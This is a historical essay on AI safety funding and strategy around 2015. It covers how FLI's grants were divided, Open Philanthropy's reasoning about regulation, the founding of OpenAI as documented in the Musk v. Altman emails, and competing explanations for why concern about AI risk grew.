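
### How the awards divide

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every award. The amounts add up to $6.70 million, a little less than the $7.1 million that FLI gives as the total, but the gap is too small to change the proportions much. Sorting the projects by what each team planned to produce gives this division:

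| Kind of work | Projects | Amount | Share of money | FLI's rough expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 22 | $3.61 million | 54% | 50% |
| Policy, strategy, ethics and economics | 8 | $2.22 million | 33% | 35% |
| Borderline | 3 | $0.42 million | 6% | none |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% | 15% |

Russell received the largest technical grant, $342,727, to study how AI systems could learn what people value by observing them. Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 for work on machine learning systems that detect when conditions differ from those they were trained for. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 for robots that explain their decisions. MIRI received $250,000 for its alignment research, much of it on simplified models of the problems that very capable systems might pose. Spread over up to three years, the grant added modestly to MIRI's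 budget.

The eight projects on policy and related subjects were more varied. They included the Oxford centre, a study of legal liability for autonomous systems, a code of ethics for AI researchers, and a study of taxes and subsidies during a transition to a fully automated economy. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, which she described as a project to work out when AI would be able to do almost anything a person can, what would happen then, and how to make it go well.

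Three projects could be classified as technical or non-technical. David Parkes of Harvard planned to use economic theory to design rules for large numbers of interacting AI systems. Michael Wellman of Michigan planned to simulate automated traders and use the results to design market rules. Selman proposed to use complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires, to predict whether superhuman AI was feasible and how quickly it might follow human-level AI. Counting all three as technical raises the technical share to 60 percent.

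Three of the technical teams, with $675,000 between them, planned to build moral principles into AI systems, which FLI's invitation had listed under "law and ethics." Moving them to that category and leaving out the borderline projects reduces the technical share to 44 percent. They seem to belong with the technical work here, though, because they assumed that somebody would build the systems their work was meant for.

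By any of these counts, FLI divided the money much as it had said it would, except that education received about half the expected share. But the balance between technical and other research depends heavily on one award, the $1.5 million for the Oxford centre, which was more than twice what the other seven projects in its category received combined. Without that award, 69 percent of the money would have gone to technical work and 14 percent to policy, strategy, ethics and economics.

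The centre, a joint project of FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge, was also meant to do technical work. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the grant as paying for "policy and technical research" by a team that would include computer scientists and mathematicians. A third is therefore probably too high an estimate of what policy and related subjects received.

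### Projects that touched on restraint

The Oxford centre came closest to studying restraint on a serious scale. Bostrom and his colleagues wrote in their project summary that "unregulated and unconstrained development could incur significant dangers." They pointed out that policy on earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technology was in use. They wanted to develop and test regulatory approaches to superintelligence before anyone could build it, because safety strategies might take decades to put into practice.

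This is a case for constraint that someone could develop into a case for delay. If safety strategies take decades and the technology may arrive sooner, one obvious option is to slow the technology down. The summary presents the problem as one of preparing policies in time, and does not propose slowing AI research.

The centre's members did discuss some options that would have required a lot of political control. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which records what the grants produced, describes two of the centre's workshops. Participants at one considered developing AGI through international cooperation on the model of the International Space Station, and those at the other discussed international governance and surveillance. A single international project might well be slower than a race between companies, but its purpose would still be to build AGI.

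Seth Baum, who had polled the AGI conference in 2009, received $100,000 to model the ways people might build superintelligence. He planned to use fault trees, a tool from safety engineering in which an analyst starts from a disaster and works backward through the events that would have to happen first. Suppose, to simplify, that a disaster requires somebody to build a superintelligence (with probability *a*), its safety measures to fail (*b*), and everybody else to fail to stop it in time (*c*), where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The overall risk is then

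a × b × c.

Alignment research lowers *b*, but halving *a* reduces the risk by the same amount as halving *b*. An analyst using this method therefore has no reason to take *a* as given, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did in their research priorities. Baum's summary reflects this by treating the creation of superintelligence as optional, which is rare in the award summaries. He hoped to help humanity avoid bad superintelligence and, "if it wishes," create good superintelligence. But his example of government action was requiring researchers to include safety measures, and he did not mention forbidding the research.

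Michael Wooldridge of Oxford received $125,000 to begin a code of ethics for AI research, drawing on medicine. He also planned to explore whether such codes could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence. Medical codes of ethics sometimes forbid an experiment, so this project could have led to the question of whether to proceed. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should mean, work directly useful to governments considering limits on them.

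At the other extreme, Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA began his summary by saying it was becoming ever clearer how people could build machines with human-level intelligence, "and indeed that they will be built." He plainly presumed that such machines were inevitable, and he received $196,650 for technical work on keeping them benevolent. In his summary, Selman reported a "general consensus" that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, which hardly fits the surveys of the time. In his technical abstract, he limited the claim to "a range of cognitive tasks," which is closer to what he told Popular Science.

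None of the other teams needed to assume that AGI was inevitable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to choose between safety projects, wrote that people would probably not have to deal with superintelligent systems for many years. Many of the technical teams were trying to make self-driving cars, aircraft software or image recognition more reliable, and their work would have been worthwhile even if AGI were impossible.

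### What the panel had to choose from

We can't tell from the award list whether FLI's reviewers were interested in slowing or stopping AI, because they could only fund proposals that somebody had submitted, and the rejected ones are not public. Suppose Baum's was the only winner among the proposals that seriously considered whether to build superintelligence. If there were five such proposals among the 300, their success rate was 20 percent, better than the overall rate of 12 percent. If there were fifty, the rate was 2 percent, and the reviewers would look hostile to the subject.

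The competition also favoured some applicants for practical reasons. With less than six weeks before the first deadline, academics who could adapt an existing line of research had an advantage, and in early 2015 many more of them worked on software verification than on technological restraint. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, reports in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners did so little work on deep learning, the most active area of AI at the time. If the awards underrepresented deep learning even though nobody involved wanted to neglect it, the lack of awards for work on relinquishment is weak evidence of hostility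 to the idea.

The people running the competition were also close to many of the applicants. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the research priorities paper, was heavily involved in administering the competition while a research fellow at FHI, which shared the largest grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, along with its own staff's friendships with several applicants. It was pleased with the review panel's decisions and thought the panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. There is no sign of favouritism, but these ties mean that the invitation, the proposals and the awards are not three independent pieces of evidence about what experts thought important.

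The choices FLI made before anyone applied are more informative. It planned to spend about half the money on computer science, mentioned a ban only in connection with weapons, and reserved its largest grants for policy.

### Tallinn's rocket

In the announcement of the awards, Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders and the sole funder of the Puerto Rico conference, compared developing advanced AI to launching a rocket, in which "the first challenge is to maximize acceleration" and steering starts to matter as the rocket gains speed. FLI had been using the line since January, when The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* quoted it and explained that, despite the headline, FLI did not aim to halt AI research.

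The comparison is good for recruiting AI researchers because it implies that they have done well so far and that their success has created a new and interesting problem. But it makes acceleration a goal, rather than just accepting that AI progress will continue. It also leaves out the most important decision about a rocket, which is whether to launch it. Launch directors routinely delay a launch when they aren't confident in the guidance system, because a rocket is very hard to fix in flight. Someone who took the comparison seriously might conclude that nobody should launch until the steering works.

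The MIRI team also used a rocket comparison, but its rocket exists only on paper, which leaves plenty of time to think about steering. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the basic equation of rocket motion and described a multistage rocket, decades before anyone could build one. MIRI hoped to do the same kind of early theoretical work on alignment.

Tallinn's line is one sentence in a press release, so it would be unfair to treat it as his considered view of AI policy, though it fits what FLI said elsewhere that year about ensuring that AI research continued. But in its annual report, FLI supported "stigmatizing the development and production of new nuclear weapons," and said it was building tools to help people avoid investing in the companies that make them. Its leaders were therefore not against restraint in general, and they evidently believed that pressure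 could influence whether people built a technology. They saw enormous benefits in AI and none in new nuclear weapons, which seems enough to explain why they treated the two differently.

### Why Open Philanthropy was wary of regulation

Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 to the awards. FLI had capped Musk's money at $6 million for this round, and Open Philanthropy's staff, who had read the first-round applications with help from the AI researcher Dario Amodei, concluded that this would leave promising proposals unfunded. They thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded the additional projects otherwise. They also wanted the field's first formal competition to go well, so that it would not discourage talented academics.

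That August they published the reasoning behind their interest in AI risk. The report, as GiveWell published it, includes a section on whether supporting the field could lead to "unwarranted or premature regulation." The staff thought the risks and policy options were poorly understood and that "advocating for regulation would be premature." They treated regulation as a possible side effect of their grants, and gave three reasons to expect that funding the field would make bad regulation less likely:

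- More careful thought about policy would make governments more likely to regulate only if regulation turned out to be necessary.
- Governments might regulate AI eventually in any case, and would do it better if people had studied the subject first.
- Technical research was especially unlikely to lead to regulation. If the public saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously, there would seem to be less need for governments to step in.

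The third reason matters most here because it favours technical work over policy work on the grounds that technical work would help keep governments out. A funder who accepted it would have had a reason to prefer alignment research even if both kinds of work reduced risk equally well. The staff did not say that this reason determined which projects they supported, and they were glad to see the Oxford centre and other policy projects among the winners. But they listed counterproductive regulation as one of two notable reservations about the grant, and did not list the opposite danger, that reassuring technical work might delay regulation that turned out to be necessary.

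None of this reasoning depends on advanced AI being inevitable. The same report says only that it "seems plausible" that people will develop such systems this century, and that confident forecasts are difficult or impossible. Open Philanthropy was cautious about regulation because it didn't know which regulation would help. That was reasonable in 2015, when hardly anyone had studied the question, but it was also a good reason to fund research on policy options, including delay. Open Philanthropy's list of questions for further investigation covers technical research, the misuse of AI, and lessons from nuclear weapons policy, but not whether anyone could or should slow AI development.

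### The Leverhulme grant and spending across the field

The year's largest research grant in this area came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, not from Musk. In December the trust gave Cambridge £10 million for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, describes a ten-year programme with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The University of Cambridge (2015) said the centre would explore the "opportunities and challenges" of AI, and asked what it would mean for people if machines became much more intelligent than they are. This remit is broader than alignment and leaves room to ask whether such machines are a good idea. Eight days later OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion for a company that intended to build advanced AI. That was nearly forty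 times the combined funding from Leverhulme, Musk and Open Philanthropy.

In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Seb Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, estimated that spending on AI safety totaled $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Spending on technical safety rose from $0.95 million in 2014 to $4.66 million in 2016, and its share of the total rose from 54 to 71 percent. Spending on strategy nearly doubled over the same period, from $0.80 million to $1.50 million, but its share fell from 46 to 23 percent.

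These are the best figures for the claim that the field narrowed after 2015, but the 2014 baseline covers only two organisations, with MIRI's whole budget counted as technical and FHI's as strategy. The split for that year therefore shows little more than that the two were about the same size. Most of the recorded technical growth in 2015 consists of MIRI's expansion and rough guesses at what DeepMind, Google and OpenAI were spending on safety. FLI's grants, which teams began to receive that September, are counted almost entirely in 2016. Strategy researchers also had more money in absolute terms than before, so the new technical funding doesn't seem to have come at their expense.

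Over a longer period the change is much larger. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions in the field rose and fell, finds that foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of the events it counts between 2005 and 2013, and 6 percent between 2024 and 2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 percent. But "foundations" includes much abstract theory about how to build safe machines, so much of the decline may be a shift from one kind of alignment work to another. The count also doesn't separate research on slowing or stopping AI, which was a small part of the field even when strategy was most of it, from other strategy work.

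## What founders and researchers said about stopping

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI." He thought the answer was almost certainly no. By December he and Musk were co-chairs of OpenAI, a new laboratory that hoped to build artificial general intelligence.

### Altman's blog posts

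Altman had already written about the danger in two blog posts, "Machine intelligence, part 1" and "part 2," in February and March. In the first, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought the machine might wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some unrelated goal.

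In the second post he called on all governments to regulate the development of such machines. Regulators would look for groups training them, and companies would periodically demonstrate what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers with no network connection and get human approval each time a system improved itself. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys."

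This was much more than the signatories of FLI's January letter had asked for. Altman also answered the objection that American rules would let another country build superhuman AI first. He thought American companies had such a large head start that a little regulation was unlikely to erase it. If he was right, a US government that wanted to delay superhuman AI could have begun with a handful of firms. Altman, who wanted the right people to build it, didn't draw that conclusion.

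### From "it can't be stopped" to "not Google"

Twelve weeks later, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was "going to happen anyway," he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI." A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation." *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, by Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the court record.

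Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI couldn't be stopped or for distrusting Google. He also considered only the most demanding restraint, in which all of humanity gives up AI. A ten-year delay would have been easier, as would a limit on general systems that left ordinary machine learning alone. His own blog post had proposed something in between.

Altman's email resembles Bostrom's parody of a scientist delighted to have won the grant to build a doomsday device. But Altman, like Bostrom, believed that the outcome depended on who built AI, which the parody leaves out. The Verge (2024) describes the email as a pitch, so it probably isn't a full account of what Altman thought.

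Sam Altman proposed an AI laboratory on June 24, 2015, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment." Altman thought the safest future was one in which many people had that power, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement." Five people would decide how to use the technology in unclear cases, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

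Altman and Musk had evidently also discussed a public letter about regulation. Altman suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, with a message about "what sort of constraints the world needs." He expected more people to support it by then. Musk answered, "Agree on all." The tactic was reasonable, but it meant that Altman would ask for constraints on AI development only after he had started a laboratory with a stake in them.

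By autumn the plans included some internal safeguards. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October email in which Altman proposed a safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board of directors' consent before anyone released technology that could compromise humanity's safety. Because both rules concern release, they would give little protection against an accident during development, which the isolated computers in his blog post were meant to prevent.

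Musk wrote that month that if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief." He meant helping to found an AI laboratory, and he suggested calling it Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach."

### The announcement and the billion dollars

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote its December 11 announcement. They said that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI "might come within reach," and that when it does, "it'll be important to have a leading research institution" that puts a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests (OpenAI, 2015).

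In their public argument, OpenAI's founders didn't mention Google, regulation, or whether anyone could stop AI, though one of them had privately raised the last question and dismissed it. The public argument claimed less than the private one and was better for it, because it required only that human-level AI might become possible. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had started from much the same uncertainty in their research priorities and asked for safety research, whereas OpenAI's founders used it to justify a laboratory that would try to be among the leaders.

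The announcement isn't a complete statement of the founders' reasoning either. Three days before it was published, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The wording has also changed since. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on FLI's website on the day of the announcement, includes a copy in which the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." The version now on OpenAI's site ends that phrase at "as possible," without "safely."

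The $1 billion pledge was partly for show. Brockman had apparently planned to announce $100 million, and Musk told him they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. The total was roughly 14 percent of the pledge, but still about five times the combined 2015 grants from Leverhulme, Musk and Open Philanthropy, though it was spread over several years.

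### What the lawsuit added

Most of these emails are public because Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The judge sent the case toward trial in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge listed as undisputed that, after months of discussion, the founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. The phrase comes from Altman's email, so the ruling isn't independent evidence, but the two sides agreed on very little else.

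At the trial that spring, Musk testified that he had wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI because in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he recalls asking Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for minding. Musk also claimed to have explained his fears to President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). If so, he went to the government before he helped start a laboratory.

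Altman instead emphasized control, saying in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) that he helped start OpenAI partly because AGI shouldn't be "under the control of any one person." That fits the 2015 emails, but it also supported his defence, since OpenAI's lawyers were arguing that Musk had sued because he couldn't get control of the company.

Neither man is an ideal witness. Musk runs a competing AI company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that his lawyer named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived people, which Altman disputed. It also reported that Altman's lawyer moved quickly through the events of 2015. The case was about money, promises and control, so the lawyers had little reason to ask why either man had thought AI couldn't be stopped. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as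 jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered the merits of the case.

The emails are better evidence than the testimony, because their authors wrote them at the time and didn't expect strangers to read them. But litigants picked which ones to release, and OpenAI published its own selection to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company all along. The founders also talked by phone and in person. One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* concluded that people at this level never rationally discuss their options. Another called that overstated, pointing out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*. The second reader seems right to be cautious, because although the emails show that Altman raised the question of stopping, he and Musk may have discussed it beyond the three sentences recorded there.

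### Whether building first follows

Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, founding another laboratory wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. That depends on how likely the new laboratory is to win, how much safer it would be, and how its arrival affects everyone else.

Let *r* be the chance of a terrible outcome if Google builds AGI with no serious rival, and *r′* the chance if Google wins against one. Let *s* be the chance if the new laboratory wins, which it does with probability *q*. Founding the laboratory reduces the risk only if

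q × s + (1 − q) × r′ < r.

If the new laboratory has no effect on Google, then *r′* equals *r*, and any chance of winning helps as long as *s* is lower than *r*. But suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 20 percent, *s* is 10 percent, and competition raises Google's risk to 25 percent. The new laboratory then needs a better than one-in-three chance of winning to reduce the overall risk. If its chance is 5 percent, founding it does harm whenever competition adds more than about half a percentage point to Google's risk.

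When OpenAI launched, Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin," but added that he liked the odds. By December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

OpenAI, Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI," began like the original Manhattan Project, with the fear that a rival would get there first. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to its new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. He called for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas.

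These emails show that within three months of OpenAI's launch, Musk was using a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. They don't establish that OpenAI made Google more reckless, because they contain much more evidence about OpenAI's thinking than about DeepMind's, and a bidding war for researchers isn't the same as a race to skip precautions.

The most direct objection came from Demis Hassabis of rival DeepMind, who wrote to Musk in January 2016 that making AI open source wouldn't magically solve the safety problem and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous." (Earlier releases of the email black out the sender's name, but The Verge identifies him from a trial exhibit.) He linked to a Slate Star Codex post about a possible "hard takeoff," where an AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. If that happens, and safe AI is harder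 to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever has a lot of hardware and few scruples.

Sutskever didn't dispute this. He replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that openness was good for recruiting in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup." Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Sutskever's answer gave up some of the openness that was supposed to help set OpenAI apart. A laboratory that reaches AGI first and keeps the science to itself is in much the same position the founders feared Google would be in, so the outcome depends on who runs it.

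In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," when OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship." They also admitted that "because it seemed so hubristic," they had not seriously considered the implications of success, although they had founded OpenAI almost two years earlier on the premise that someone better than Google should build AGI.

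### The founders' reply

The founders could answer that competition had already begun. Google owned DeepMind, whose stated purpose was to build general AI, and the founders could not stop it by declining to start a laboratory of their own. On this view, abstaining would have left *r* unchanged and given up whatever influence they might have had. A credible laboratory could recruit researchers who cared about safety, and Altman expected it to win support for regulation too.

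They also thought a counterweight might make the leader behave better even if it never overtook the leader. In the formula, this means *r′* is lower than *r*. Brockman made a related argument in answers he drafted for Wired in March 2016, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check." He added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers.

This is a decent argument and may have been correct, but anyone who distrusts the current leader can use it, including people who distrust each other. Musk used it for OpenAI in 2015. In 2018, having lost confidence in OpenAI, he told the video game executive Gabe Newell that he was pursuing AI through Tesla, for "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest." He later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI as well. Each new laboratory gives the next founder another rival to worry about, and the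 belief that somebody will build AGI anyway becomes more accurate partly because people act on it. The race model assumes a set of competing teams, but here people kept using the same argument to start new ones.

The founders did sometimes consider slowing a competitor down. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who worked with Musk and advised OpenAI, texted him that there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down," referring to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way." In the messages The Verge describes, neither of them suggested that OpenAI or Tesla might slow down in exchange.

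Musk also had some misgivings. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early supercomputer for OpenAI, and Huang sent it. Musk wrote that the goal was safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions."

### Hinton, Aguirre and later memories

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, expected harm from AI but did not justify continuing his research by saying that AI was inevitable. "The Doomsday Invention," Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in the New Yorker in November 2015, includes a conversation between the two men. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of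 discovery is too sweet." He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet."

In 2023, after leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI, Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He had also stopped quoting Oppenheimer. He could have made the same argument in 2015, but he chose to give a different reason. Both reasons may have been sincere, but his earlier answer should make readers a little wary of later accounts in which everyone had carried on because AI was coming anyway. Curiosity and ambition would have been enough for many researchers, including some who never said so to a journalist.

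Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, has recalled that there was no competition among giant companies in 2015. He now argues against building AGI, and that competition is one of his main worries, so the contrast with the present may be especially vivid to him. He seems right that nobody was yet racing to sell general-purpose AI, and Musk's complaint that Google had no counterbalance supports this. But the companies were already competing for researchers. In February 2016 Brockman reported that one researcher was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and that Apple was offering $550,000 in cash and, he thought, not getting anyone good.

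If the rivalry of 2015 was mostly over a few dozen researchers at a few American companies, it was probably a better time to negotiate a slowdown than any since. Little money was at stake by later standards, and Altman himself thought American firms were far enough ahead to put up with some regulation. He saw the need, though few others would have, since the systems of the day could barely hold a conversation. The answer "almost definitely not" was less obvious in May 2015 than it came to look once several companies were racing.

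## Why the discussion changed around 2015

The people involved give different reasons for the change. Altman's emails are mostly about Google. Selman told the Puerto Rico conference that a series of events had changed researchers' minds, the main one being that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Conn credited Bostrom's book, the conference, the letters and Musk's money. Some critics think famous people who knew little about AI set the terms of the discussion.

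Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions about who would change their minds, and when.

| Proposed cause | Dates | What one would expect if it mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2012 onward | Gradual change that starts with the researchers closest to the results, and earlier forecasts of AGI |
| Company money | 2013 to early 2014 | Worry about who controls AI, with company researchers at the centre |
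| *Superintelligence* | July–September 2014 | Change among the book's readers, focused on the control problem |
| Warnings by Musk, Hawking and Gates | October 2014 to January 2015 | A jump in press coverage and political interest, with less effect on researchers |
| FLI's coalition building | Mid-2014 to January 2015 | A sudden rise in public support, without much change in private opinion |

### Deep learning

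The AAAI panel had felt no urgency in 2009, when AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered a neural network in an image recognition contest and won with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old, but Burden and colleagues explain that better hardware allowed researchers to make them large. A graph in their history shows the computing power behind leading systems doubling about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then about every 5.7 months until around 2015. Over five years, the old rate multiplies computing power by about 6 and the new one by nearly 1,500.

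The dates fit well, and Selman is a good witness because he had co-chaired the panel. But if these results were enough to cause alarm, the people who produced them should have been the most alarmed, and mostly they weren't. LeCun and Ng, two of the best-known neural network specialists, were among the best-known doubters in 2015. Hinton was gloomy about how governments would use AI, but he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. The 2016 surveys didn't find researchers giving earlier dates than before, either. Deep learning seems to have removed a good reason for ignoring the subject without persuading most researchers that AGI was near.

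Burden and colleagues also say that deep learning gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, and that this encouraged experiments in a field that had been largely theoretical. That is plausible for later years, but it can't explain much about the technical research that FLI funded in 2015, because so little of it concerned deep learning.

### Company money and DeepMind

Technology companies noticed the results quickly. Google hired both students when it bought Hinton's start-up in March 2013. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI. Facebook hired LeCun that December. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Baidu hired Ng in May. Most of this happened before FLI existed, and all of it before Bostrom's book came out.

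DeepMind was unusual because its founders openly intended to build general AI, and after the sale they had Google's money to do it. This is the best explanation for the founding of OpenAI, since Altman and Musk repeatedly raised the danger of Google building general AI first. It also helps explain why so many Google employees came to Puerto Rico.

It is less obvious why company money should have made researchers more interested in safety, since a company might prefer its staff not to discuss whether its main project could kill everyone. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) suggests that employers had to listen to AI researchers because they were so scarce that specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In its clearest example, from 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google announced that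 it would not renew the contract. If researchers already had some of this power in 2015, they could have asked their employers for more than extra safety research.

But companies had a reason to prefer technical work, because they can fund research on how to make a product safe much more comfortably than research on whether to make it. In the early 2010s, DeepMind gave people who wanted to study alignment more time and money than universities could, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

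### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book became a New York Times bestseller, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* notes that Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it. BioEdge summed up what the experts thought of the idea as "Not much." Oren Etzioni, one of the unimpressed experts, replied to Bostrom in Fortune (2015) that AI "won't exterminate us" and would instead help people solve real problems.

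This is roughly what one would expect if the book mattered most to people outside AI research. Altman recommended it on his blog three months before he emailed Musk about starting a laboratory, and both men had read it by then. They could act on a book in a way most professors couldn't. Burden and colleagues say only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding.

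Bostrom's book probably influenced what people worried about more than when they started worrying. He spent much of it on the control problem, which he treated as something clever people could make progress on by thinking. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo objected to this approach in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), arguing that writers on superintelligence had treated the danger "as a technical rather than a political challenge." They asked how to match a machine's goals to its programmer's, but rarely questioned the economy the programmer worked in.

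To show what this leaves out, Pueyo imagines a world of lightly regulated markets in which the technical problem of alignment has been solved. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. Superintelligent managers would therefore push down wages, taxes and eventually payments to the firms' own shareholders, and even the rich would lose out, although nothing had malfunctioned. One can doubt the economics and still accept that solving alignment wouldn't settle whether building superintelligence was a good idea.

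Pueyo traces the choice between "friendly" and "hostile" superintelligence to Yudkowsky's writing in 2001, so the technical approach was well over a decade old when the funding arrived. MIRI had research problems ready to describe to donors, while no comparable institute had a list of open problems about stopping AI.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

The three men's warnings were prominent, but they did not start everything. According to Popular Science, FLI planned the Puerto Rico meeting at least six months in advance, so the planning began by July 2014, before Musk's warning that October. Gates spoke more than two weeks after FLI published its letter.

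The celebrity warnings weren't independent of FLI's organising either, and both were partly the work of a single network. By January, Hawking, Musk and Bostrom all sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. Hawking and Musk also advised CSER, FLI's partner in the conference.

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, gives the celebrities a much larger role. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) calls them "expanding experts," people with undoubted expertise in one field who make public claims about another. Galanos compiled a chronology of their statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced the effects on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos found that these statements systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat,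 and that people with expertise in AI were largely absent from the debate.

A chronology like this can show that officials took up a celebrity's warning, but not what they would have written without it. Galanos also begins in 2014, which is too late to show whether the discussion was already growing.

The claim that experts were absent seems to describe the news coverage better than what experts did. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists the president of AAAI, all three founders of DeepMind and Google's Peter Norvig among the first signatories of FLI's letter. Popular Science complained that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers behind the letter, while both relied on Musk and Hawking. In May, FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) was still trying to correct this, recommending Scott Alexander's list of researchers' opinions to readers who had heard only from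 "public figures."

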